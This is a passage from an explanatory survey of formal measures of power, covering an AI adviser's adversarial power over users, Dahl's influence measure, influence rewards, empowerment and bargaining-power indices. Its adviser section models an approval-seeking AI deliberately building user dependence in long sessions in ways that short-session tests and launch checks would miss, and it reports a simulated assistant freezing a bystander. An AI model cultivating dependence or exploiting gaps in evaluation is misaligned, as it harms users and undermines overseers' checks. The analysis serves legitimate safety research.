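Suppose an adviser tells our traveller which road to take, and the traveller obeys with probability ε and otherwise follows the best plan. If the gate is open, the best plan is to go left and the worst advice is to go right, so the traveller is guaranteed an average of 10(1 − ε) + 6ε, or 10 − 4ε. If the gate is shut, the best plan is to go right and the worst advice is to go left, so the guaranteed average is only 6 − 6ε. A traveller who obeys half the time is guaranteed an average of 8 if the gate is open and 3 if it is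 shut.

Oberman measures the adviser's power differently, by how far its messages could push events away from the course they would take without it. The measure is the largest change the adviser could make to the probability of any event, where an event can involve both the states that occur and the actions the person takes. In a single step, this change is at most ε. An adviser to a traveller who would otherwise choose the better road has a power of ε whether the gate is open or shut, even though the traveller loses 4ε from bad advice in one case and 6ε in the other. Oberman accepts that a trivial change and a catastrophic one can get the same score. There are two definitions because a person wants to know what they can still secure, while anyone judging a threat has to count the ability to do damage as power.

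### How control is lost

Oberman's central lemma is that relying more on an adviser never increases the utility a person can guarantee, whatever their utility function, and never reduces the adviser's power. The lemma requires the adviser to be able to recommend anything the person could have done alone. A more influential adviser can then imitate a less influential one by using its extra influence to recommend whatever the person was about to do, so it can cause any harm the weaker adviser could. Without this condition, more influence can leave an adviser worse off. For example, an adviser that can only say "go right" but wants a traveller to go left does worse the more the traveller obeys.

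A second result shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guaranteed value falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and a person who follows 5% of the advice, this limit is 5, out of a possible total of 10. A small amount of reliance could in principle lose half the possible total because the adviser can mislead the person at many steps, and each mistake can reduce the rewards at all later steps. At 10% reliance the limit equals the possible total, so it no longer guarantees anything.

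Besides what an adviser could do with a user's reliance, Oberman works out when the adviser would benefit from increasing it. In this part of the model, the adviser seeks the user's approval, which rises with reliance. Suppose a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 now, because it is slightly less helpful, but raises reliance from 0 to 0.01 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. With γ at 0.95, sending this message at the start of a 15-round session produces later gains worth about 0.097, slightly less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session, the gains are worth about 0.102. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to answer helpfully throughout the shorter session but to build some dependence in the longer one. If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the adviser builds dependence for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of its advice.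 With γ at 0.99, it continues until the user follows about 90%.

Oberman chose the figures for illustration and the link between reliance and approval is an assumption, so the exact values mean little. But they show why testing an adviser in short conversations could miss the problem. Checking at launch that no single message can shift a person's behaviour by more than ε doesn't help either. Every message passes because ε is defined as the share of behaviour that follows the advice, and the adviser can raise ε later.

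Oberman considers two other safeguards. An outside limit on ε restricts how much of the person's guarantee can disappear, but the adviser may still have a reason to build reliance up to that limit. Wiping the adviser's influence often enough, as with the 15-round sessions, removes that reason. Neither safeguard undoes past harm. If someone has sold their house on bad advice, limiting future reliance won't get it back. Both safeguards can also keep people from relying on good advice.

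The model's simplest and probably least realistic assumption is that the person either obeys a message or acts as if they had never read it. A real driver might hear an unexpected instruction to turn, guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Oberman shows that a person who can use advice in this way is guaranteed at least as much as one who can't, but no more than they could secure without an adviser. It is an open question whether their guarantee also falls steadily as reliance grows. The model also leaves out the harm that advice might do by causing people to lose skills they no longer practise or by changing what they want.

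### Freedom as non-domination

Oberman's use of the worst case comes from Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On the more familiar view, people are free if nobody gets in their way. Pettit also requires that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" while losing little or nothing by it (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*).

The minimum in Oberman's formula applies the same standard. Suppose a person gets 1 per round by making the right choice, and a kind adviser always recommends whatever the person was about to do. The person still gets 1 per round, but can guarantee only 1 − ε, because they could not resist if the adviser changed. Oberman also defines an overall index of loss, which credits an adviser for the good it actually does and is 0 for the kind adviser. So the person has lost power but is no worse off, and it seems right to measure the two separately.

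Neither Oberman's formula nor Li and Dennis's covers everything that Pettit meant by domination. According to Hamilton, Pettit defined it as the capacity to interfere in someone's choices "with impunity and at will". Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms already have this kind of power over their users. For example, someone shopping for an engagement ring may use a private browser window so that targeted adverts don't give away the surprise. The algorithm has not interfered, but the shopper has changed their behaviour to prevent it from doing so. Hamilton proposes giving users ways to hold the algorithms and their developers to account.

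Both formulas measure an agent's capacity to interfere, but not whether it can do so with impunity. Under Oberman's definition, an adviser has the same power whether its maker would face a ruinous lawsuit or no consequences. In the Attack-Defense game, the attacker loses 3 by attacking, but the victim's exposure would be 3 whatever the attacker lost. We could account for impunity by counting only harmful actions that reduce the agent's own payoff slightly or not at all, but then we would need to know the agent's payoffs.

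*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a further difficulty for very capable AI systems. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. A formal power to override is not enough if nobody can use it in practice. When an AI system far outperforms the people overseeing it, the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, and redesigning the institution may not help. Oberman's users are in a milder version of this position, since they are always free to ignore the advice but hardly ever do if ε is close to 1.

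The worst case can also seem too pessimistic. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, instead calculates how likely a person is to achieve each goal given the AI system's actual policy. A traveller whose gatekeeper always opens the gate can count on both roads under this measure, but only one under a worst-case measure. Using the actual policy requires reliably predicting what the system will do, which is hard if one doesn't trust it. A worst-case measure doesn't need this prediction, but it does require knowing everything the adviser could say, how each message would affect the person and how often the person obeys. That is also a lot to know about a chatbot that can write almost any text.

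### Harm and help

Someone who could greatly help another person also has power over them, which adversarial power doesn't measure. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) measures the whole range from help to harm. In the gate example, the traveller gets 10 if the gatekeeper wants only to help them and 6 if the gatekeeper wants only to harm them, a difference of 4. De Luca divides this by the difference that everyone together, including the traveller, could make. If both wanted the traveller to do badly, the gatekeeper would shut the gate and the traveller would go left anyway, for a payoff of 0. The full range is therefore 0 to 10, and the gatekeeper controls 4/10 of it.

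The gatekeeper's usual behaviour determines how much of this range is harm and how much is help. In the table, the traveller can see the gate.

| Gatekeeper's habit | Traveller's usual payoff | Possible further harm | Possible further help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Always shuts | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The third column is Li and Dennis's adversarial power. Harm and help add up to 4 in every row, so De Luca's measure is the same for all three gatekeepers. It is positive even for the gatekeeper who always shuts the gate, whose adversarial power is 0. But it doesn't distinguish a traveller who has much to lose from one who has much to gain, and someone deciding whether to buy protection needs to know which they are.

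The two measures also give different results when fog hides the gate. If the traveller takes the left road without seeing the gate, adversarial power rises from 4 to 10, because the gatekeeper's hostility comes as a surprise. De Luca's measure stays at 4/10 because it uses a new equilibrium for each attitude the gatekeeper might have. In equilibrium, a traveller who faces an enemy expects a shut gate, takes the right road and gets 6. The measure therefore suits cases where hostility is known in advance better than cases of sudden betrayal. We can calculate it without knowing anyone's habits, but we need to know the payoffs and how people would play if their attitudes changed.

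## Power as influence on another agent's choices

Adversarial power and De Luca's measure both depend on how much the traveller could gain or lose. An older approach is based on whether one agent can change what another does, regardless of payoffs. Dahl introduces it in *The Concept of Power* (1957) with two street scenes. In the first, someone standing on a street corner commands every driver to keep to the right, and they all do. In the second, a police officer at a junction orders drivers who would have gone straight on to turn, and they turn. Only the officer has power over the drivers, because those in the first scene would have kept to the right without the command.

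### Dahl's measure

For Dahl, A has power over B insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. The amount of power, M, is the difference that A's act w makes to the probability of B's response x:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks politely and the chance stays at 1%, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. In the gate example, if the traveller can see the gate, shutting it raises their chance of going right from 0 to 1, so M is 1. In fog, the traveller does the same thing whether the gate is open or shut, so M is 0.

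M can also be negative. If a son would stay at home unasked, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, M is −1. Dahl calls this negative power, and M measures it whether or not the father intended the effect.

Each value of M describes one act and one response, so it is hard to compare two agents' power overall. Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the people who parked near his office from overstaying. Dahl thought one could not say who had more power without first deciding that the students and the parkers were comparable, and that this decision depended on the purpose of each study. M also leaves out what the act costs A, which the economist John Harsanyi later added to the definition.

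Dahl deliberately set aside the question of causation, so M estimated from records can be high even when there is no influence. Suppose the gatekeeper shuts the gate whenever it rains, and travellers avoid the muddy left road in the rain without ever looking at the gate. M estimated from these records would be 1, although the gate makes no difference. Dahl and two colleagues met a similar problem when they ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions from 1946 to 1954 followed each senator's votes. A senator who had no influence, but always correctly guessed which side would win and voted with it, would rank first. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Solving it requires knowing what senators did before each vote, and such records hardly existed.

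During a six-day research sprint, Gatlen Culp, who was studying AI at MIT, extended Dahl's measure to coalitions and to acts with more than two options. Culp describes the resulting note, *Mathematical Foundations for Power Analysis*, as partially abandoned and warns that it may contain errors. But it identifies real limits of the measure, including that M loses information about chains of influence. Suppose a mayor has an M of 0.5 over the gatekeeper, who has an M of 1 over the traveller. The mayor's M over the traveller is then 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the gatekeeper always obeyed but the traveller noticed the gate only half the time, and a mayor who wanted more control would need to know which link was weak.

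Culp also objects that there is no principled way to compare power in different domains, which Dahl had conceded, and that it is unclear which actions and controllers to consider. For example, shutting the gate has an M of 1 compared with opening it, but an M of 0 compared with hanging up a "road closed" sign that travellers believe, because they go right in both cases. And if the gatekeeper follows the mayor's timetable, we could credit either of them with the power.

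### A reward for influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) turned influence on another agent's choices into a reward that a program can calculate while it learns. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the neural networks, which were tiny by current standards.

To find the influence of agent k on agent j, the program replaces k's action with each of the alternatives and works out how j would have responded. It then averages j's policies over all of k's possible actions, weighting each by how likely k was to take it. The average describes how j would appear to act to someone who couldn't see what k did. The influence of k's actual action is the distance between j's actual policy and this average:

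cₖ = Σ D[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

where p(aⱼ | sⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | a′ₖ, sⱼ) p(a′ₖ | sⱼ)

Here aₖ and aⱼ are the agents' actions, sⱼ is what j observes, and a′ₖ runs over every action k could have taken. The top line sums over all the other agents j. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, weighted by j's actual policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's two probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are the same, and is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. Agent k's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward from the game, c is its influence, and α and β are weights.

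If the gatekeeper shuts the gate half the time and the traveller can see the gate, the traveller's average policy is to go left half the time. The traveller always goes left when the gate is open, so opening it has an influence of log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. Shutting it also has an influence of 1 bit. If the gatekeeper shuts the gate only one time in ten, opening it has an influence of log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, since the traveller usually goes left anyway. Shutting it has an influence of log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The average influence is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

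Jaques and colleagues prove that this average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much an observer learns, on average, about one agent's action by seeing the other's. Mutual information is symmetric, so an observer learns as much about the gate from the traveller's road as about the road from the gate, although only the gatekeeper influenced anyone. The reward avoids this ambiguity by comparing j's behaviour given k's action with what j would have done if k had acted differently. Scoring each action separately also helps an agent learn which of its actions were influential.

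In the gate example, when shutting the gate is rare, this reward is larger for each shutting than for each opening. A gatekeeper who cared only about influence would therefore shut the gate more often, until it was shut half the time and the average influence reached its maximum of 1 bit. With the usual payoffs of 10 and 6, the traveller would then get 8 on average, compared with 10 from a gatekeeper who always opens the gate and has no influence.

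### Apples and boxes

The experiments turned out better for the influenced agents. Jaques and colleagues used two games in which five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but they all do better if they all cooperate.

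The experiments used three versions of the reward. In the simplest, the program read the other agents' policies directly, and influence ran only from agents with the reward to agents without it. In the second, agents sent each other symbols and earned the reward for influential messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to estimate its own influence.

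One baseline was ordinary agents trained with A3C, a standard method. The researchers also trained control agents that had the same extra capabilities as the influence agents, such as seeing others' actions or sending messages, but no influence reward. These controls matter because seeing others' actions improved results by itself. In all three versions, the influence agents collected more reward than the matching controls for at least most of training. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training. It includes earlier agents by Edward Hughes and colleagues, which lost reward if their earnings differed too much from the rest of the group's.

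| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Agents averse to inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the ordinary agents in both games, but none beat the inequality-averse agents in both. The influence agents had a harder task, because they could see only each other's actions, while the inequality-averse agents could see each other's rewards. The scores come from the best settings found, with five random runs for each. The researchers dropped Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because the group's total rises when there is one less competitor.

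### Whose gain?

A higher total doesn't show whose interests the influence served, which is essential to some definitions of power. De Luca quotes the economist Samuel Bowles, who considers it sufficient for power that A can use sanctions to change B's actions in ways that further A's interests, while B can't do the same to A. Dahl's M and the influence reward are the same whether or not a gatekeeper collects a toll on the right road, but only a gatekeeper who collects one fits Bowles's description.

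In at least some of the experiments, the influenced agents benefited. One influencer in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going to fetch an apple and to stand still otherwise. Agents that couldn't see the apples could then tell from its movements whether there were any. Informing them had no value to the influencer in itself, but it was a good way to change what they did.

The reason to expect a benefit is stronger when influence works through messages. Jaques and colleagues rewarded listeners' actions only with apples, so a listener had no reason to respond to a message unless responding helped it. Across 100 training runs with different settings, agents that were more open to influence also tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). This fits the idea that listeners respond to messages that help them, though agents that learn well in general might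 both earn more and use messages better. In Cleanup, the best results came from rewarding messages only for their influence, not for the speaker's own apples. The researchers caution that their agents met repeatedly, so listeners would have learned to ignore a speaker that sent misleading messages. A speaker that meets each listener only once might not have this reason to be reliable.

The argument about messages doesn't extend to physical actions, because a traveller can ignore a gatekeeper's advice but not a locked gate. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence another in an uncooperative way. They also built a small test in which one agent could free another from a box. Ordinary agents ended up never opening the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. The supply of apples was endless, so freeing a competitor did little harm to the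 agent that opened the box. Opening it earned a large reward because it changed what the trapped agent did next. Locking up a free agent would also have changed that agent's behaviour, had the game allowed it, and the formula has no term that favours releasing over locking up.

### What an agent could do

The influence reward has the same blind spot as Stavrianos's IMPACT. A gatekeeper who always opens the gate scores 0 bits, because the traveller's actual policy and average policy are the same. Empowerment avoids this by measuring potential influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

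E = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action, or its sequence of actions over several steps, S′ is what its sensors register afterwards, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel, the most information that a sender can reliably get through to a receiver. In empowerment, the agent is at both ends, sending with its actions and receiving with its sensors. It doesn't have to behave in the way that achieves the maximum.

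Suppose the gatekeeper's sensors register which road the traveller takes. The table compares three measures for a traveller who can see the gate.

| How often the gate is shut | Dahl's M | Mutual information | Gatekeeper's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One time in ten | 1 | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Half the time | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

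M and empowerment don't depend on how the gatekeeper usually acts, so they describe power that the gatekeeper has but may not use. They differ when there are more options, because a gatekeeper who could send the traveller down any of four roads would have an empowerment of 2 bits, while M can never exceed 1. Calculating either one requires knowing how the traveller would respond to actions the gatekeeper never takes. Salge and colleagues define the channel by what happens when someone intervenes to set the agent's action, so the gate that happens to shut in the rain would correctly score 0.

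If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Clements and Polani, in *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents*, used this to simulate a simplified game of Ultimate Frisbee, with two players a side on a 20-by-20 grid. A player in open space can move to any of four neighbouring squares or stay put, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A player holding the disc can throw it to any of 399 squares, which gives 8.64 bits.

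Clements and Polani counted the outcomes that a player and a teammate could reach together, as if the team were one agent, and had each player choose the action that left the most outcomes open. The players moved into open space, fetched the disc, passed it to each other and intercepted their opponents' passes, although no tactics were programmed in. They couldn't score, because the model included no goals. When looking ahead, the players assumed that their opponents would stand still.

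### Sharing a world

An opponent who acts unpredictably can lower an agent's empowerment. Suppose a prankster secretly swaps the signposts for the two roads on a random one night in ten. A traveller who picks "left" then ends up on the right-hand road a tenth of the time. This uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the same as before, and it reduces the traveller's empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53. If the prankster swaps the signs on a random half of nights, the traveller's choice has no effect on where they end up, and empowerment is 0. If the prankster swaps them every night, empowerment returns to 1 bit, because a traveller who knew about the swap could still reach either road.

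Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat other agents in this way, as interference. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and everyone else's actions add noise. With one direction of movement, an agent's empowerment is

E = ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise)

where signal and noise are variances. With a signal of 15 and background noise of 1, the agent has 2 bits. If a neighbour's movements add 4 to the noise, it has only 1 bit.

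The noise each agent faces depends on how the others use their actions, so the agents' empowerments have to be calculated together. Each agent spreads a limited budget of effort over its possible actions to get the most control, taking the others' choices as fixed. The calculation repeats this for one agent after another until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. It approximates the effects of actions as small and proportional to the actions themselves. The equilibrium only determines each agent's empowerment in a given state. To choose its next action, each agent temporarily assumes that the others do nothing and moves towards states where its own empowerment is higher.

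In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent could turn only its own. When one agent was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker agent's pendulum back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both pendulums could stand upright, though each agent usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The researchers then made one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. This help let the other agent keep its pendulum upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone.

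They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. When no agent maximised empowerment, the flock settled on a single direction, and each agent gradually lost control over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, every agent except the leader maximised the leader's empowerment. Those agents lined up together, and the leader moved against them.

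Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Jaques and colleagues, whose agents are rewarded for influencing others regardless of who benefits. The stronger pendulum received no reward for influencing the weaker one. It dominated only because the weaker one's movements interfered with its control over itself. Two pendulums are much simpler than a society, but they show that domination can result from a motive that doesn't involve other agents.

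An agent can also lose empowerment because someone else is getting help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which an assistant moves boxes around a small grid to help a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. The paper measures how much information the bystander's actions carried about where everything would be three steps later, given how the agents actually behaved. The bystander's loss is how much lower this amount is with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

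Across 400 random layouts, divided equally between four kinds of assistant, the bystander lost out in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The paper counts any loss, however small. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. When it tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, the bystander lost out in 96% of layouts. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance and froze the bystander to stop them. When it maximised the user's empowerment, the figure was 27%. They think this was because the calculation already accounted for random movement by the bystander.

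In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant didn't move the box, because the user never needed to go there. An agent with the influence reward might have moved it, as in the test by Jaques and colleagues, but only because freeing the bystander would change its behavior.

### Changing choices and changing welfare

An agent can change another's choice while barely affecting their welfare. When the right road is worth 9.9, for example, shutting the gate changes which road the traveller takes but lowers their payoff by only 0.1. The table compares this case with one in which a detour around the shut gate lowers the traveller's payoff without changing their choice of road. In every row, the traveller can see whether the gate is open and gets 10 if it is.

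| Situation when the gate is shut | Traveller's choice | Greatest influence on choice | Traveller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left road pays 0, right road pays 6 | Changes to right | 1 bit | 4 |
| Detour on left road pays 7, right road pays 6 | Stays left | 0 bits | 3 |
| Left road pays 0, right road pays 9.9 | Changes to right | 1 bit | 0.1 |

With the detour, the gatekeeper can make the traveller lose 3 without changing which road they choose. When the gatekeeper normally opens the gate, adversarial power equals the loss in the last column. It would rank the three situations quite differently from Dahl's M or the influence reward.

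This happens because a traveller's choice depends only on which road is better, not on how much better it is. If the detour is worth 6.1, the traveller loses 3.9 when the gate is shut, but the choice of road doesn't change. If the detour is worth 5.9, shutting the gate makes the traveller switch to the right road and lose 4. The loss grows by only 0.1, but the gatekeeper's possible influence jumps from 0 bits to 1. A real traveller who sometimes makes mistakes would change more gradually, but the choice would still not depend on the total loss.

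The result also depends on what we count as a choice. If we record the whole route instead of only the turn at the fork, taking the detour is a different choice from taking the ordinary left road, and the gatekeeper again has up to 1 bit of influence. Describing choices in more detail can therefore reveal influence that a coarse description misses, but it also means counting changes that nobody cares about.

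Empowerment shares this weakness. At a shut gate, the traveller can arrive by the right road or walk up the left one and be sent back. These outcomes are distinguishable, so the traveller's empowerment is still 1 bit, even though one of them is useless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls work. If the robot blocks the goals and enables seven switches unrelated to them, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step. That makes eight options per step and a total of 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. If the robot instead disables the switches and lets the person reach any goal, there are only 13 possible histories, because the person can reach one of four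 goals at one of three times or reach none. That gives log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore enable the switches and block the goals.

Counting only information about a person's goals doesn't solve the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface that 90% of the time gives people whichever of two results they want, and otherwise fails. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about what the person wanted. If someone rewires the interface so that each request produces the other result, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but nobody gets what they want. The prankster who swaps the signposts every night has the same effect on an unsuspecting traveller.

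Culp also concluded that a complete analysis of power needs utilities. But influence is still relevant to welfare. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that people who can reliably reach whichever of several distinct goals they have must have some empowerment. Someone with two equally likely goals and a 90% success rate, for example, must have at least 0.53 bits. Very low empowerment is therefore a sign that someone can't get what they want, but people with high empowerment may be unable to as well.

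In less contrived settings, people's empowerment often goes together with how much outcomes reveal about their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The measures were clearly correlated, but they agreed on the best state in only 58% of environments. These environments favoured agreement, since every outcome was a possible goal for somebody and there were no useless switches to flip.

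## Power as the effect of one's preferences on the outcome

An agent can get nearly everything it wants without having any influence over the outcome. Görlach and Motz (2024) illustrate this in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* with two players who each want as much of a cake as possible. With 90% probability, player 1 receives the whole cake and the game ends. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a split, which player 1 can accept or refuse. If player 1 refuses, neither gets any cake. Player 2 proposes to keep it all, and player 1, who gains nothing by refusing, accepts.

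Görlach and Motz give player 1 a power of 0 because its preferences don't affect the outcome. If player 1 wanted player 2 to have all the cake, player 1 would still receive it nine times out of ten and would still accept the proposal the rest of the time. Player 2 has a power of 1 because its preferences determine everything that chance doesn't. Economists often treat a player's expected share as its bargaining power, and by that measure player 1, who expects 90% of the cake, would have more power than player 2, who expects 10%.

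### Votes and power

Voting researchers noticed long ago that a large share of the votes need not bring much power. Suppose party A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass.

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a party's power by how often it is pivotal when the parties join the yes side one at a time, in random order. The pivotal party is the one whose votes bring the total to at least 51. B is pivotal only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. A is pivotal in the other four orders, so the parties' shares of power are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

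The Penrose-Banzhaf index instead counts the winning groups that would lose if a given party left. The winning groups are A with B, A with C, and all three together. Each group needs A, but only the first needs B and only the second needs C. Dividing these counts by their total of 5 gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for A, B and C. On both indices, B has no more power than C, despite having 49 times as many votes.

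Neither index takes account of how the parties negotiate, such as who makes the first offer or who can delay a decision. Görlach and Motz wanted a measure for games in which such rules matter.

### Acting on another player's preferences

Görlach and Motz first work out the equilibrium of the game as it is. Then they give player i the utility function of another player, j, leave everyone else's alone and work out the new equilibrium. They value both outcomes by i's real utility function, and the difference shows how much i's own preferences mattered. Finally, they divide it by the difference that a dictator could make:

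ρᵢ = average over j of [vᵢ(actual) − vᵢ(i acts as j)] / [vᵢ(all act as i) − vᵢ(all act as j)]

Here vᵢ is always i's actual utility, and "acts as j" means acting on j's utility function. The average includes each distinct utility function among the other players once and leaves out any that would make the denominator 0.

In the gate example, suppose the gatekeeper gets 1 if the traveller goes right and 0 if left. The traveller can see the gate and has the usual payoffs. With only two players, "i acts as j" and "all act as j" are the same, so we need just three cases.

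| Whose preferences they act on | Result | Gatekeeper's utility | Traveller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on their own | Traveller goes right | 1 | 6 |
| Both on the gatekeeper's | Traveller goes right | 1 | 6 |
| Both on the traveller's | Gate open, traveller goes left | 0 | 10 |

The gatekeeper's power is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 1. The traveller's is (6 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 0. The traveller still picks the road, but a traveller with the gatekeeper's preferences would pick the same one.

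A timetable that kept the gate open would reverse these numbers. The traveller would go left, and the gatekeeper's preferences would make no difference. If the timetable kept the gate shut, the traveller would go right on either player's preferences. The denominator would be 0 for both players, so neither player's power would be defined. Görlach and Motz exclude such games by requiring a conflict of interest: each player must prefer the result when everyone acts on its preferences to the result when everyone acts on some other player's.

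### Five axioms

Many formulas could express the idea that power is the effect of one's preferences on the outcome. Görlach and Motz use five axioms to choose between them.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Null players | A player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0. |
| Local dictators | Given what the others really want, a player has a power of 1 if the outcome is always what it would be if everyone shared that player's preferences, whatever those were. |
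| Compound games | If chance selects one of several games and everyone sees which, a player's power is the average of its power in each, weighted by their probabilities. |
| Proportionality | If a smaller change in a player's preferences has the same effect as a larger one, the player's power is proportionally greater. |
| Irrelevant extensions | Adding further hypothetical preferences to the analysis changes nobody's power. |

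The compound-games axiom applies only if the games give the same payoffs when all the players agree. For instance, the gatekeeper might control the gate on a random half of days, while the timetable keeps it open on the others. Each player would then have a power of 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1.

Görlach and Motz prove that only their formula satisfies all five axioms. The axiom on extensions restricts the formula to utility functions that some player actually has. The axiom on compound games then requires a weighted sum of payoffs, possibly plus a constant. Because a null player must score 0, the constant must be zero and the payoffs must enter as differences. The dictator axiom sets the scale and excludes payoffs from cases in which the other players' preferences have also changed. The proportionality axiom determines how to weight one replacement against another.

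The axioms don't require power to be positive. Görlach and Motz describe a bargaining game that resembles three allied countries choosing how strongly to respond to an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dove wants 0, a moderate wants 0.5 and a hawk wants 1, and each loses utility in proportion to its distance from the result. The dove makes the moderate an offer. If the moderate refuses, the moderate and the hawk bargain and settle on 0.75. The dove can therefore offer 0.25, which is as close to 0.5 as 0.75 is, and the moderate accepts.

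The dove and the moderate each have a power of 0.5, but the hawk has a power of −0.25. If the hawk had acted as a moderate, the real moderate could have held out for 0.5, which the hawk prefers to 0.25. That replacement contributes (0.25 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.5. If the hawk had acted as a dove, the result would still have been 0.25, so that replacement contributes 0.

An earlier measure by Napel and Widgrén considers only small changes in preferences, so it can miss a player's influence altogether. In an example from Görlach and Motz, the first player wants an outcome of 1 and makes a single offer to a second player, who wants 2. If the second player refuses, the outcome is 2.5. The second player therefore accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and the first offers 1.5. The offer would be the same if the first player wanted 1.1, so a measure based on small changes would assign the first player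 no power. But if the first player wanted 2, the offer would be 2. Görlach and Motz's formula gives each player a power of 0.5.

### Averaging over preferences

The formula describes power given the players' actual preferences. To judge a set of rules before anyone's preferences are known, Görlach and Motz average this power over a chosen distribution of preferences, much as POWER averages over goals. They did this for a committee that sends bills to three legislators. When the legislators could amend any bill and the committee had to send one, the committee's power was 0. It rose to 0.24 when the committee could withhold a bill, and to 0.64 when the legislators could only accept or reject its bill.

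The voting indices are special cases of this average. In a vote, the formula gives a party a power of 1 if switching its vote would change the result and 0 if it wouldn't. For example, if A and B vote yes and C votes no, A and B each have a power of 1 because the motion would fail if either switched. The powers in a single vote therefore need not add up to 1.

If every combination of votes is equally likely, as when each party tosses a fair coin, the average is the Penrose-Banzhaf index before normalisation. A can change the result unless B and C both vote no, so its value is 3/4. B can change the result only when A votes yes and C votes no, so its value is 1/4, and C's is also 1/4. Dividing each value by their total, 5/4, gives the shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

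For the Shapley-Shubik index, each possible number of yes votes must be equally likely, and so must each combination of votes with the same number of yes votes. Unanimous votes are then more common than with coin tosses. B and C both vote no a third of the time instead of a quarter, so A's power is 2/3. Both results assume that parties vote for what they want. They also need a convention for unanimous votes, because the formula is undefined when there is no conflict of interest. Görlach and Motz again use 1 for a party that could change the result and 0 for one that couldn't.

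### Mixed preferences

Replacing one utility function with another is an all-or-nothing change. De Luca, in *A mathematical theory of power*, lets players keep their own preferences while giving some weight to other people's. In these "F-games", a player i who is influenced by j maximises

Uᵢ = f × Uⱼ + (1 − |f|) × uᵢ

where uᵢ is i's own utility function and f is between −1 and 1. With f at 0, i is free of influence. Near 1, i acts almost entirely for j's sake, and near −1 almost entirely against j. De Luca calls f the actual power of j over i.

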